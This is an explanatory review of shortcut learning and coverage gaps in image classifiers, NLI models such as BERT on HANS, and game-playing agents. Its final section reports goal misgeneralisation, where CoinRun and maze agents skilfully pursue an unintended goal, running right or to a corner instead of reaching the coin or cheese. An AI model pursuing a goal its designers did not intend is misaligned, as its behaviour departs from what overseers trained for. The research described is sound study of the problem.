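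Specialisation scores, like accuracy on the withheld combinations, rose with the number of training combinations and were higher in separate networks. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. They also ran a more direct test with digits in different positions. Their main network, ResNet-18, ends with a pooling layer that averages over positions, which makes the output less dependent on where a digit is. Without that layer, accuracy on digits in withheld positions fell to the baseline.

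### A missing view or a misleading one

A missing combination also creates a correlation. If the training data include the Thunderbird only from the front and another car, the Mitsubishi Lancer, only from the side, viewpoint predicts the car perfectly. A network could then learn the shortcut of answering "Lancer" for every side view. If the training data include each of five cars from $k$ of the five viewpoints, knowing the viewpoint narrows the possible cars from five to $k$. Adding combinations therefore both fills in missing views and makes viewpoint a weaker cue.

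By the definitions of Ye and colleagues, the shift in this experiment is entirely a correlation shift. Take the car as the label and viewpoint as the irrelevant feature. Every viewpoint occurs in both training and test, so $D_{\text{div}}$ = 0. Each viewpoint has a probability of 1/5 in both sets. In training it goes with $k$ cars, each with probability $1/k$, and in the test it always goes with one other car. The differences for each viewpoint add up to $k \times 1/k + 1 = 2$, so

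$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2} \times 5 \times \frac{1}{5} \times 2 = 1$$

This is the highest possible value, and it is the same for every $k$, although accuracy on the withheld combinations depends heavily on $k$. The measure therefore cannot be used to predict how much adding combinations will help.

Shared networks did much worse than separate ones even though both trained on the same images, so missing views alone cannot explain the gap. This suggests that part of the failure was a shortcut. Madan and colleagues point out that a separate network does not have to preserve information about the other task. A shared network has to represent viewpoint, which makes viewpoint easy to use as a cue for category. But representing viewpoint could also hurt the network in other ways, for example by leaving fewer neurons that respond to a car at every angle.

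Which wrong answers the network gives would be better evidence. A network that relies on viewpoint should mistake the side of a Thunderbird for a car whose side view was in the training data. This test is informative only when training includes few combinations of car and viewpoint. When it includes 20 of the 25, the training data contains all four other cars from that angle, so any wrong answer would fit the prediction.

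A network might instead recognise the Thunderbird by something visible only from the front, such as its grille. The grille is part of the car, and from the side it is absent rather than misleading, so this failure is better described as a coverage gap. The network can learn from other cars how fronts and sides generally relate, but it cannot fully infer from them what the side of this one looks like.

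### Small objects in the corners of pictures

An object's size and position can be just as unfamiliar as the viewpoint. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) found in *Corner Cases* that objects in ImageNet pictures are usually near the centre and take up about half the picture on average. They cut objects out of these pictures, filled the holes with an image-editing model, and pasted each object back at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or one from another category. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scored 80.2 per cent on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

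| Object's share of the picture | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| 14% | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| 6% | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |

Position hardly mattered for a large object. Shrinking a centred object from the largest to the smallest size lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points when the object kept its own background, and changing the background at the largest size lowered it by 17. Doing both lowered it by 61 points, far more than the two separate drops combined (44 points). The network evidently relied more on the background when the object was small, so an unfamiliar size made the shortcut more harmful. Small objects also lose detail, which would make them harder to recognise even for a network trained on many of them.

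Newer training recipes and architectures did not solve the problem. ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, scored 85.9 per cent on ordinary pictures, but for the smallest objects on other backgrounds it scored 20.2 per cent in the centre and 15.0 per cent in the corner. In a harder version, Fatima and colleagues put nine dog breeds and a turtle on backgrounds that strongly suggest another category, such as volleyball. ResNet-50 recognised none of the smallest animals when they were in the corner.

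### Why reweighting cannot replace missing examples

Wiles and colleagues write the ideal weight for a training example with attributes $y$ as

$$W(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(y)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution the model should be ready for. Suppose each of the 25 combinations of car and viewpoint should make up 4 per cent of the data. In the 3,400 training images of Biased-Cars, a combination with a share of 0.4 per cent would have about 14 images, each with a weight of 10. With a share of 0.04 per cent, it would have about one image, with a weight of 100. With no images the formula divides by zero, and there is nothing to which a weight could apply. However large the weight, a group with no examples adds nothing to the loss and cannot change the network.

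Group DRO has the same limitation because it weights each group by its loss, and a group with no examples has no loss. Last-layer retraining also needs examples from the group, but they can come from data collected later.

Experiments by Fatima and colleagues show how much more new examples can achieve. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on 400 altered pictures per category, with 80 from each of the four easiest groups and 10 from each of the other eight. On the hardest groups, which had objects of the two smaller sizes on other backgrounds, accuracy rose from 16.5 per cent to 57.6 per cent. Last-layer retraining then raised it to 59.8 per cent, while Just Train Twice, which repeats the examples that a first network got wrong, reached only 46.5 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning with equal numbers of pictures from all 12 groups averaged 62.2 per cent.

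Some of this improvement may come from a new shortcut. The researchers appear to have paired each object category with backgrounds from a single other category, so the network could have learned these pairs during fine-tuning. A test with new pairings would show how much of the improvement came from recognising small objects.

### What can fill the gap

The most direct remedy is to collect the missing combinations. Results from Madan and colleagues suggest that developers don't need all of them, because a network can apply what it learns from some combinations to others. This assumes that the developers know which attributes will vary and that the network learns to treat them separately.

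Developers can also generate the missing images. A rendering program can show a car from any angle given a three-dimensional model of it, but the network then has to transfer what it learns to real photographs. A learned image generator needs no such model. Wiles and colleagues used CycleGAN, a network that changes one attribute of a picture, such as its colour, and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. CycleGAN helped less than pretraining when attribute values were absent from the training data. Such a generator can only produce attribute values it has seen examples of. It might turn a blue shape red if it has seen other red shapes, but it would have no examples of what the unseen side of a car looks like.

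Simple augmentation works if it imitates the change in the images the network will be used on. In tests by Wiles and colleagues, random changes of colour were essential on two datasets of coloured objects but harmed performance on tissue slides. Turning a photograph of a car upside down or shifting the car to one side cannot reveal a part that the camera missed. Augmentation can also make a network more dependent on other cues. Fatima and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained without augmentation with one trained with a modern combination of methods, some of which blend or erase parts of pictures. With augmentation, accuracy on the smallest objects rose from 38.6 to 49.1 per cent when they were in the centre of their own backgrounds, but fell from 7.0 to 4.5 per cent when they were in the corner of other backgrounds.

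Broader pretraining relies on the earlier data containing the missing views, or at least on the network learning features from it that carry over to them. Wiles and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet was among the best methods they tested when some attribute values were absent from training. It brought large improvements on SmallNORB, a collection of photographs of toys in which the varying attribute was the horizontal viewing angle. It did not consistently help on tissue slides and wildlife photographs, which look less like ImageNet. Fatima and colleagues also tested a vision transformer that was pretrained with CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, and it still recognised only 5.6 per cent of the smallest objects in the corner of other backgrounds. The fine-tuning may have undone some of the benefit of the wider data.

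An architecture can also separate the factors, as the two networks for category and viewpoint did. That design requires labels for both factors and assumes that neither is needed to recognise the other. Wiles and colleagues found little benefit from methods for discovering separate factors without such labels.

The difficulty depends on which attribute is the label. On the coloured-shapes data, Wiles and colleagues found that every method could name the colour of an unseen shape perfectly, but naming a shape was harder when its colour was new. Networks evidently learn to ignore some attributes more easily than others, so a model will not necessarily fail on an attribute value missing from its training data.

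### The same algorithms on both kinds of shift

Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training (ERM) with 15 specialised algorithms. Four of their datasets mainly had a diversity shift, such as camera-trap photographs taken in new places. Three mainly had a correlation shift: Colored MNIST, in which the link between digit and colour reverses in the test set; CelebA, in which hair colour is correlated with gender; and NICO, which shows animals and vehicles in different settings.

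One of the algorithms, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), needs training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. It looks for a rule that is as good as possible in every environment at once, without adjustment. In its usual form, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, it adds a penalty to the average loss $R_e$ in each environment $e$:

$$\min_f \sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

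Here $w$ is a number that multiplies the network's scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the network would do better in some environment with more or less confident scores, the derivative is not zero and the penalty applies.

Suppose colour predicts the right label 90 per cent of the time in one environment and 80 per cent in another. A classifier that uses only colour does best overall by assigning a probability of 85 per cent to the label colour predicts, which corresponds to a score of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. The derivative is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 in the first environment and 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = +0.087 in the second. Ordinary training adds the two derivatives, which cancel out, so it leaves the rule unchanged. IRM squares them before adding them, so they cannot cancel and the rule incurs a penalty. A rule based on shape that is equally reliable in both environments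 can avoid this penalty.

The next table gives accuracy on the whole test set, not worst-group accuracy, for ERM and four of the other algorithms. VREx penalises differences in loss between environments, and RSC discourages the network from relying on its dominant features.

| Algorithm | Diversity shift, average | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5% | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
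| Group DRO | 68.9% | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| VREx | 70.0% | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| RSC | 71.1% | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% |

Every algorithm that ranked above ERM on one kind of shift ranked below it on the other. Group DRO averaged lower than ERM under diversity shift mostly because of the camera-trap photographs, on which it scored 36.8 per cent and ERM 42.6 per cent. Giving more weight to the hardest training locations evidently did not make the network more accurate at new ones.

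IRM doubled ERM's accuracy on Colored MNIST but did slightly worse than ERM on CelebA, and its small advantage on NICO was within the margin of error. Colored MNIST suits IRM unusually well because it has one strong cue whose reliability differs between training environments. Ye and colleagues also chose the settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA using data from the test environment, which developers would not normally have. The results support choosing a remedy to fit the type of shift, but most of the differences outside Colored MNIST are small.

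### Several shifts at once

Real data often combine these problems. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested 26 methods on spurious correlation, rare attribute values, absent attribute values and combinations of these. They used five datasets with controlled shifts, including SmallNORB, which varies the camera angle. They also used three real-world collections of wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides. The table shows the average accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way and with three other methods. AutoAugment applies an automatically chosen mixture of image alterations.

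| Method | Controlled data, no pretraining | Controlled data, pretrained | Real-world data, no pretraining | Real-world data, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| AutoAugment | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

Jeon and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet made more difference than the choice of algorithm. Augmentation helped further on the controlled data, but on the real-world data it helped only when combined with pretraining. They also found that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with the others. This seems to conflict with the results from Ye and colleagues, but that study mostly compared ways of learning from the same images, usually with a network that was already pretrained. Pretraining and augmentation, which produced the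 largest gains for Jeon and colleagues, add new images or variations.

Spurious correlation was the hardest of the three shifts, and adding either of the others to it lowered accuracy very little. This ranking depends partly on how severe the researchers made each shift. Only 1 per cent of the training examples contradicted the spurious cue, whereas in the tests with missing values, training still included other values of the same attribute. A weaker correlation or more missing values might have reversed the order.

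Jeon and colleagues also tested models that combine vision and language, without training them on the datasets. On SmallNORB, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 80.2 per cent with its best prompt, while LLaVA-1.5, a smaller open model, reached 90.1 per cent. These scores are averages over all camera angles and lighting conditions, so they do not show which views caused the errors. On the tissue slides, where guessing would be right half the time, GPT-4o scored only 58.1 per cent, so its broad training had evidently not prepared it for this kind of image.

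## Word overlap in sentence-pair tasks

In text, a program can count how often some misleading cues disagree with the correct label, which researchers can rarely do with photographs. The best-studied example comes from natural language inference (NLI), where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. The premise "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" implies the hypothesis "Tourists helped the lawyer", so the correct label is "entailment". The other labels are "contradiction", for a hypothesis the premise rules out, and "neutral", for one it neither implies nor rules out.

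A model could label some sentence pairs correctly by predicting "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This rule fails if the premise is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctors". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted how often the rule works in MNLI, a crowdsourced training set of 392,702 pairs. Among pairs with complete overlap, it was right 2,158 times and wrong 261 times. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to treat such pairs as contradictions and apply the overlap rule to the rest.

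### The HANS test

To test whether models use the rule, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs with complete word overlap. In half of them, the premise implies the hypothesis, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50 per cent. They generated the pairs from templates and chose verbs that often appear in the relevant constructions in MNLI, so unfamiliar verbs are unlikely to explain the errors.

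They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which was one of the best models at the time. BERT is a transformer that learns from a large body of text, partly by predicting hidden words, before developers fine-tune it for a task. It scored 84 per cent on ordinary MNLI pairs. The next table gives its accuracy on HANS for three versions of the overlap rule.

| Version of the rule | Pair for which it fails | Accuracy when the rule is right | Accuracy when the rule is wrong |
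|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in any order | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken run of words | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause or phrase | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

These one-sided errors are strong evidence of a shortcut rather than unfamiliarity. Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they got 75 per cent of the entailment pairs and 77 per cent of the non-entailment pairs right. BERT misclassified every pair with a swapped subject and object, although the same version of BERT had done well in earlier work on grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects.

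McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, enlarging it by about 8 per cent. BERT got almost all of HANS right, and its MNLI score rose slightly. To check whether BERT had only memorised the templates, they repeated the experiment but left some templates out of training. BERT's accuracy on swapped subjects and objects rose from 0 to 100 per cent even when it had not trained on that template.

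However, when the added data contained only passive sentences that do not imply the hypothesis, BERT's accuracy on passive sentences that do imply it fell from 100 to 0 per cent. BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, answering "no" whenever the premise was passive. On a separate set of comparisons between animals, in cases where the overlap rule fails, the added pairs raised accuracy from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones.

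### Removing the counterexamples

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) asked how many counterexamples a model needs. They compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained on about ten times as much text. They also studied a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The training set for this task, QQP, has 364,000 pairs, and pairs that share the same words usually have the same meaning. PAWS tests the exceptions, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped.

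| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT, base size | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT, large size | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, base size | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, large size | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining helped substantially on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. One possible explanation for the HANS result is that the pretraining text was varied enough for the models to handle patterns missing from MNLI. But Tu and colleagues found that MNLI did contain such patterns. They counted 727 pairs with complete overlap and no entailment, under 0.2 per cent of the training set. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably with a different matching rule.)

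To test whether these counterexamples mattered, they ranked the non-entailment pairs by overlap and progressively removed them, starting with the highest. Accuracy on HANS fell for every model. After they removed 6.4 per cent, most pretrained models did no better than models trained from scratch, although the largest RoBERTa did slightly better. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop.

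The 6.4 per cent appears to be a share of the whole training set, or about 25,000 pairs. The researchers therefore removed far more than the 727 pairs with complete overlap, including many with only partial overlap. Removing them also made overlap a more reliable cue in the remaining data. The experiment shows that pretrained models depend on high-overlap counterexamples, but not that a few hundred pairs alone account for their success.

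The number of counterexamples needed also depends on how hard the pattern is. QQP has 247 pairs like those in PAWS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on nearly 12,000 examples from each test, they quickly reached 100 per cent on HANS but struggled to reach 90 per cent on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more complex grammar. (Experiments with game-playing agents measure doses of counterexamples more exactly.)

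Models also learn slowly from counterexamples. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stopped training when MNLI accuracy levelled off would have kept a model that relied more on word overlap than one trained longer. This fits the statistical skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described.

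### Training on related tasks

Someone has to know the cue to write counterexamples by hand, so Tu and colleagues tried multi-task learning, which trains one network on several datasets at once with a separate output layer for each. When MNLI was the main task, they added another NLI dataset and the paraphrase data. When QQP was the main task, they added the NLI data, including HANS.

The base-sized BERT's accuracy rose from 62.5 to 68.2 per cent on HANS and from 36.1 to 45.9 per cent on PAWS. RoBERTa improved from 42.6 to 51.7 per cent on PAWS but did not improve on HANS. Accuracy on ordinary examples changed by at most about one percentage point.

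The extra tasks evidently helped BERT learn from counterexamples already in QQP, rather than supplying counterexamples of their own. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 counterexamples from QQP, BERT's accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9 to 38.2 per cent, almost back to its level without the extra tasks. Removing 228 random QQP pairs lowered it only to 44.3 per cent, as did removing all 727 counterexamples from MNLI. This is the clearest of their experiments because the removal was small and had a matched control.

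The pattern of gains on HANS also supports this. About 85 per cent of MNLI's 727 counterexamples break the version of the rule that ignores word order. Multi-task learning raised BERT's accuracy on the part of HANS that tests this version from 75.8 to 89.5 per cent. It raised accuracy by less than three points on the other two parts, for which MNLI has few counterexamples.

### Repeating forgotten examples

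In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) found a way to use existing counterexamples without knowing which cue they contradict. They call a training example forgettable if a model gets it right and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right. Using a simple model that ignores word order, they found 63,390 forgettable examples in MNLI. In the full training set, the sentences in entailment pairs share more words on average than those in other pairs, but among the forgettable examples they share fewer.

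Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI and then again on only the forgettable examples. The second round raised accuracy on HANS from 62.9 to 70.5 per cent and lowered accuracy on MNLI from 84.4 to 83.1 per cent. When the second round used the same number of random examples instead, HANS accuracy rose only to 63.6 per cent. The same method raised PAWS accuracy from 34.5 to 48.8 per cent. Since the method added no new data, some of BERT's errors after the first round came from giving too little weight to counterexamples already in the training set.

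### Fewer examples or a different preference

In these experiments, models stopped relying on word overlap to the extent that training included counterexamples and gave them enough weight. Pretraining seems to have reduced the number of counterexamples they needed. The need for counterexamples would also explain why better pretraining helped so little on PAWS, whose pattern is harder and has fewer counterexamples in training.

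But pretraining could also have changed which cue the models preferred before they saw any counterexamples. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on data that fit a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well, so that only the model's inductive bias determined which rule it learned. The paper concludes that pretraining can teach a model to prefer grammatical rules, but only with abundant data.

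A preference of this kind did not protect most pretrained models from the removal of counterexamples. Preferring grammar when both rules fit equally well may not be enough when word overlap is easy to detect and nearly always gives the right answer. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a similar pattern in small networks. A classifier built on pretrained features used an easy and a hard feature about equally when both were weak predictors, but strongly preferred the easy one when both were reliable.

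The two explanations are also compatible. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites an earlier finding that a feature's influence can be predicted from how easily a model can extract it after pretraining and how much evidence fine-tuning provides for it. If pretraining makes word order and grammar easier to extract, it both shifts the model's preference towards them and reduces the number of counterexamples needed. The experiments by Tu and colleagues do not separate these effects. Separating them would require comparing models with different pretraining at several controlled numbers of counterexamples, starting from zero.

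### Newer language models on HANS

Chat models can answer NLI questions without fine-tuning. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) prompted GPT-4o and it scored 91 per cent on MNLI and 82 per cent on HANS, compared with 84 and 52 per cent for the BERT model they fine-tuned. The improvement is large, but it doesn't show how GPT-4o would behave after training on MNLI. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

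A higher HANS score can also be misleading. When Min and colleagues added a structured diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 87 per cent on HANS but fell to 75 per cent on MNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, so the model answered "no" more often, which helps on HANS because models tend to answer "yes" too often there. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) uses accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS as its key measure of reliance on shallow rules, but a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score on that half.

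Low scores can be misleading too. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, language models with up to 32 billion parameters scored only 50 to 57 per cent on HANS after training on 32 NLI examples. Some were also close to guessing on new examples from the dataset they had trained on, so they may have learned too little of the task to have a shortcut. The best case for a shortcut is a model that scored 83 per cent on the familiar dataset and 57 per cent on HANS. (Cues from sentence structure in large language models belong with the tests on altered questions.)

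### Question-answering tests that share the shortcut

Many researchers test a model on another existing dataset for the same task instead of building a test like HANS. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* They studied models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer a question by selecting words from a passage. These models can use shortcuts, such as choosing an answer that appears near words from the question in the passage.

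For each of five known shortcuts, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut answers correctly and those that it does not. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut by how much its accuracy dropped from the first group to the second. They then compared the ranking of models by shortcut reliance with their ranking on each test set, using Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

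Here $C$ is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.8 means the rankings agree on 90 per cent of pairs, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half. The table's last column gives the average relative drop in accuracy when a model is trained on each dataset instead of on SQuAD, measured on questions that the shortcuts cannot answer.

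| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Shortcut reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ordinary test) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Two of the five OOD datasets were much worse than an ordinary test at identifying the models that relied least on shortcuts. One reason is that datasets can share shortcuts, and a model that uses those shortcuts still scores well. Shared shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA gave the best ranking even though training on it produced one of the models most reliant on shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that unusual formatting in SearchQA and Natural Questions may affect scores more than shortcuts do. Their comparison covers only five known shortcuts, so a dataset that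 ranks models poorly here could still expose reliance on other shortcuts.

### Finding cues automatically

HANS and the question-answering study both depend on researchers already suspecting a cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the search for cues in *UNMASK*. They have a language model read unlabelled training examples and propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks for it in a text. They then use statistical tests to keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. For MNLI, this reduced 625 candidates to 10, including three versions of word overlap.

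A pattern in the data may not influence the trained classifier, so the next step tests for this by editing the text. GPT-4o rewrites a sentence pair to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label reliably falls, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the pattern. For example, removing overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 percentage points on average. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right answer.

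By this test, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. The three that only BERT used combine words such as "no" or "never" in the hypothesis with certain words in the premise. Both models were trained on MNLI, so this is some evidence that pretraining can affect which cues a model uses. However, RoBERTa may have used these three cues at first and learned to ignore them from counterexamples in MNLI.

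The cue that most strongly predicted its label was "always" or a similar word in the premise paired with "never" or a similar word in the hypothesis. Neither model passed the test for this cue, although removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as removing ordinary negation. The cue appears in only about 1 per cent of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to establish an effect. The edits also removed any other listed cues in the same text, so the measured effects may overstate each cue's influence.

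Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed cues to form groups for several existing remedies. The best remedy for NLI raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from about 52 to 65 per cent. It gives rare groups extra weight and adds a simple helper model that receives only the cues, so that the main model has to learn something else. But in experiments by Tu and colleagues, the base-sized BERT had reached 62.5 per cent with longer fine-tuning and no information about the cues.

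Retraining only the last layer did not help BERT on HANS, but it raised worst-group accuracy from 59 to 72 per cent on identifying toxic comments. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the failure on HANS to grammatical information that a new output layer cannot reweight.

The method can find only cues that a short program can detect, so it misses cues such as topic and style. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on human preferences between chatbot answers and found that the preferences were linked to length and formatting. They did not test whether any model trained on those preferences uses these cues, so for chat models the method has so far found only possible shortcuts.

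## Game-playing agents in CoinRun and Go

In a video game, researchers can choose exactly how many training examples contradict a misleading cue, which is hard to do with crowdsourced sentences. In CoinRun, a small share of such examples was enough to correct an agent's behaviour. But in the board game Go, programs trained against a pattern that had beaten them still lost to variations of it.

### A coin that never moved

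CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only thing that earns a reward. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out actions and training makes the ones that lead to a reward more likely.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place. They then tested it on new levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

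An agent that runs to the right will collect some coins in passing, so its score means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.1 per cent of them, while a simple program that switched at random between three ways of moving right collected it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could easily account for the difference.

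Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) repeated the experiment and also tested the agent with an invisible coin. The agent's average reward hardly changed, which is good evidence that seeing the coin had little influence on where the agent went.

### How many coins had to move

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random position in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of levels. The more often they moved the coin in training, the less often the agent ran to the end of the level without collecting it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels was enough to prevent the failure.

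Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions, and an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20 per cent of the level learned to collect them anywhere in it. They placed coins in steps of 10 per cent of the level's length, which allows three positions in that range, so about two-thirds of the training levels would have had the coin short of the end. That is a far larger share of counterexamples than in the 2 per cent experiment, but over a much narrower range. The agent evidently needed neither a large share of counterexamples nor examples of every position.

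The share of training levels that must break the usual pattern differs between games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was usually in the top left corner, ordinary training failed unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of levels. When the cheese was usually on a dish that could be anywhere in the maze, separating the two in about 1 per cent of levels was enough. This fits Koch and colleagues' hypothesis that agents tend to learn rules that are simple in terms of movement, such as always going right or always going to one corner.

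### Why researchers call it goal misgeneralisation

Koch and colleagues first called this an objective robustness failure, but later adopted the name goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Shah and colleagues contrast this with a loss of ability. When they turned an agent's view upside down in another game, the agent got stuck. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a badly chosen reward, since it occurred in CoinRun even though training rewarded only the coin.

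Koch and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent if doing so helps predict its behaviour, without assuming that the network represents the goal anywhere. Their analysis of CoinRun shows why this caution matters. The training method uses two connected networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were much higher near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them.

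The researchers then made the end wall passable. An actor following the critic's estimates should have stayed at the wall or gone back to it, but the actor kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The same training had therefore produced two shortcuts, the critic's based on the wall and the actor's on moving right.

CoinRun also clearly shows a coverage gap. The 100,000 training levels varied in almost everything, but the coin was always at the end. The lack of levels with the coin elsewhere made the shortcut possible, and the agent's inductive bias led it to learn "go right" rather than "go to the coin". When the coin was moved, the agent still ran competently to the end, which shows that it had learned a shortcut. If the coin's new position had merely disrupted its behavior, it would not be expected to do this.

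Training can also leave out situations because the games end too early. In a grid game by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could collect shields for protection. One agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

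Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. They also warn that developers may not be able to anticipate all the kinds of variety that training needs.

### Searching for the revealing levels

A shortcut can persist through ordinary training if the levels that expose it are rare. Suppose the mouse can earn at most 1 point per level, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels. If always going to the corner earns 0 points in those levels and 1 point in the rest, the average is 0.99. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could therefore produce a mouse that always goes to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of levels that expose the shortcut is no larger than the shortfall from the best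 possible average that training leaves.

They propose training on regret instead, which is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent actually gets. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of an agent with decision rule $\pi$ in level $\theta$, its regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

and the aim of training is to minimise the largest regret:

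$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\; G(\pi;\theta)$$

The agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in the revealing levels, however rare they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent that scores close to the best possible result on this measure also earns close to the best possible reward on any mixture of the levels considered.

The idea resembles group DRO but needs no group labels. It also avoids focusing training on levels that no agent can solve, because their regret is zero. A method that focused on the levels with the lowest rewards might train heavily on them.

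A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and makes the agent train on them more often. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every version of this method succeeded when 1 per cent of the generated levels were revealing, while ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. The most advanced version, ACCEL, also edits levels to make similar ones. When the researchers gave it the exact best reward for each level, it succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share of revealing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

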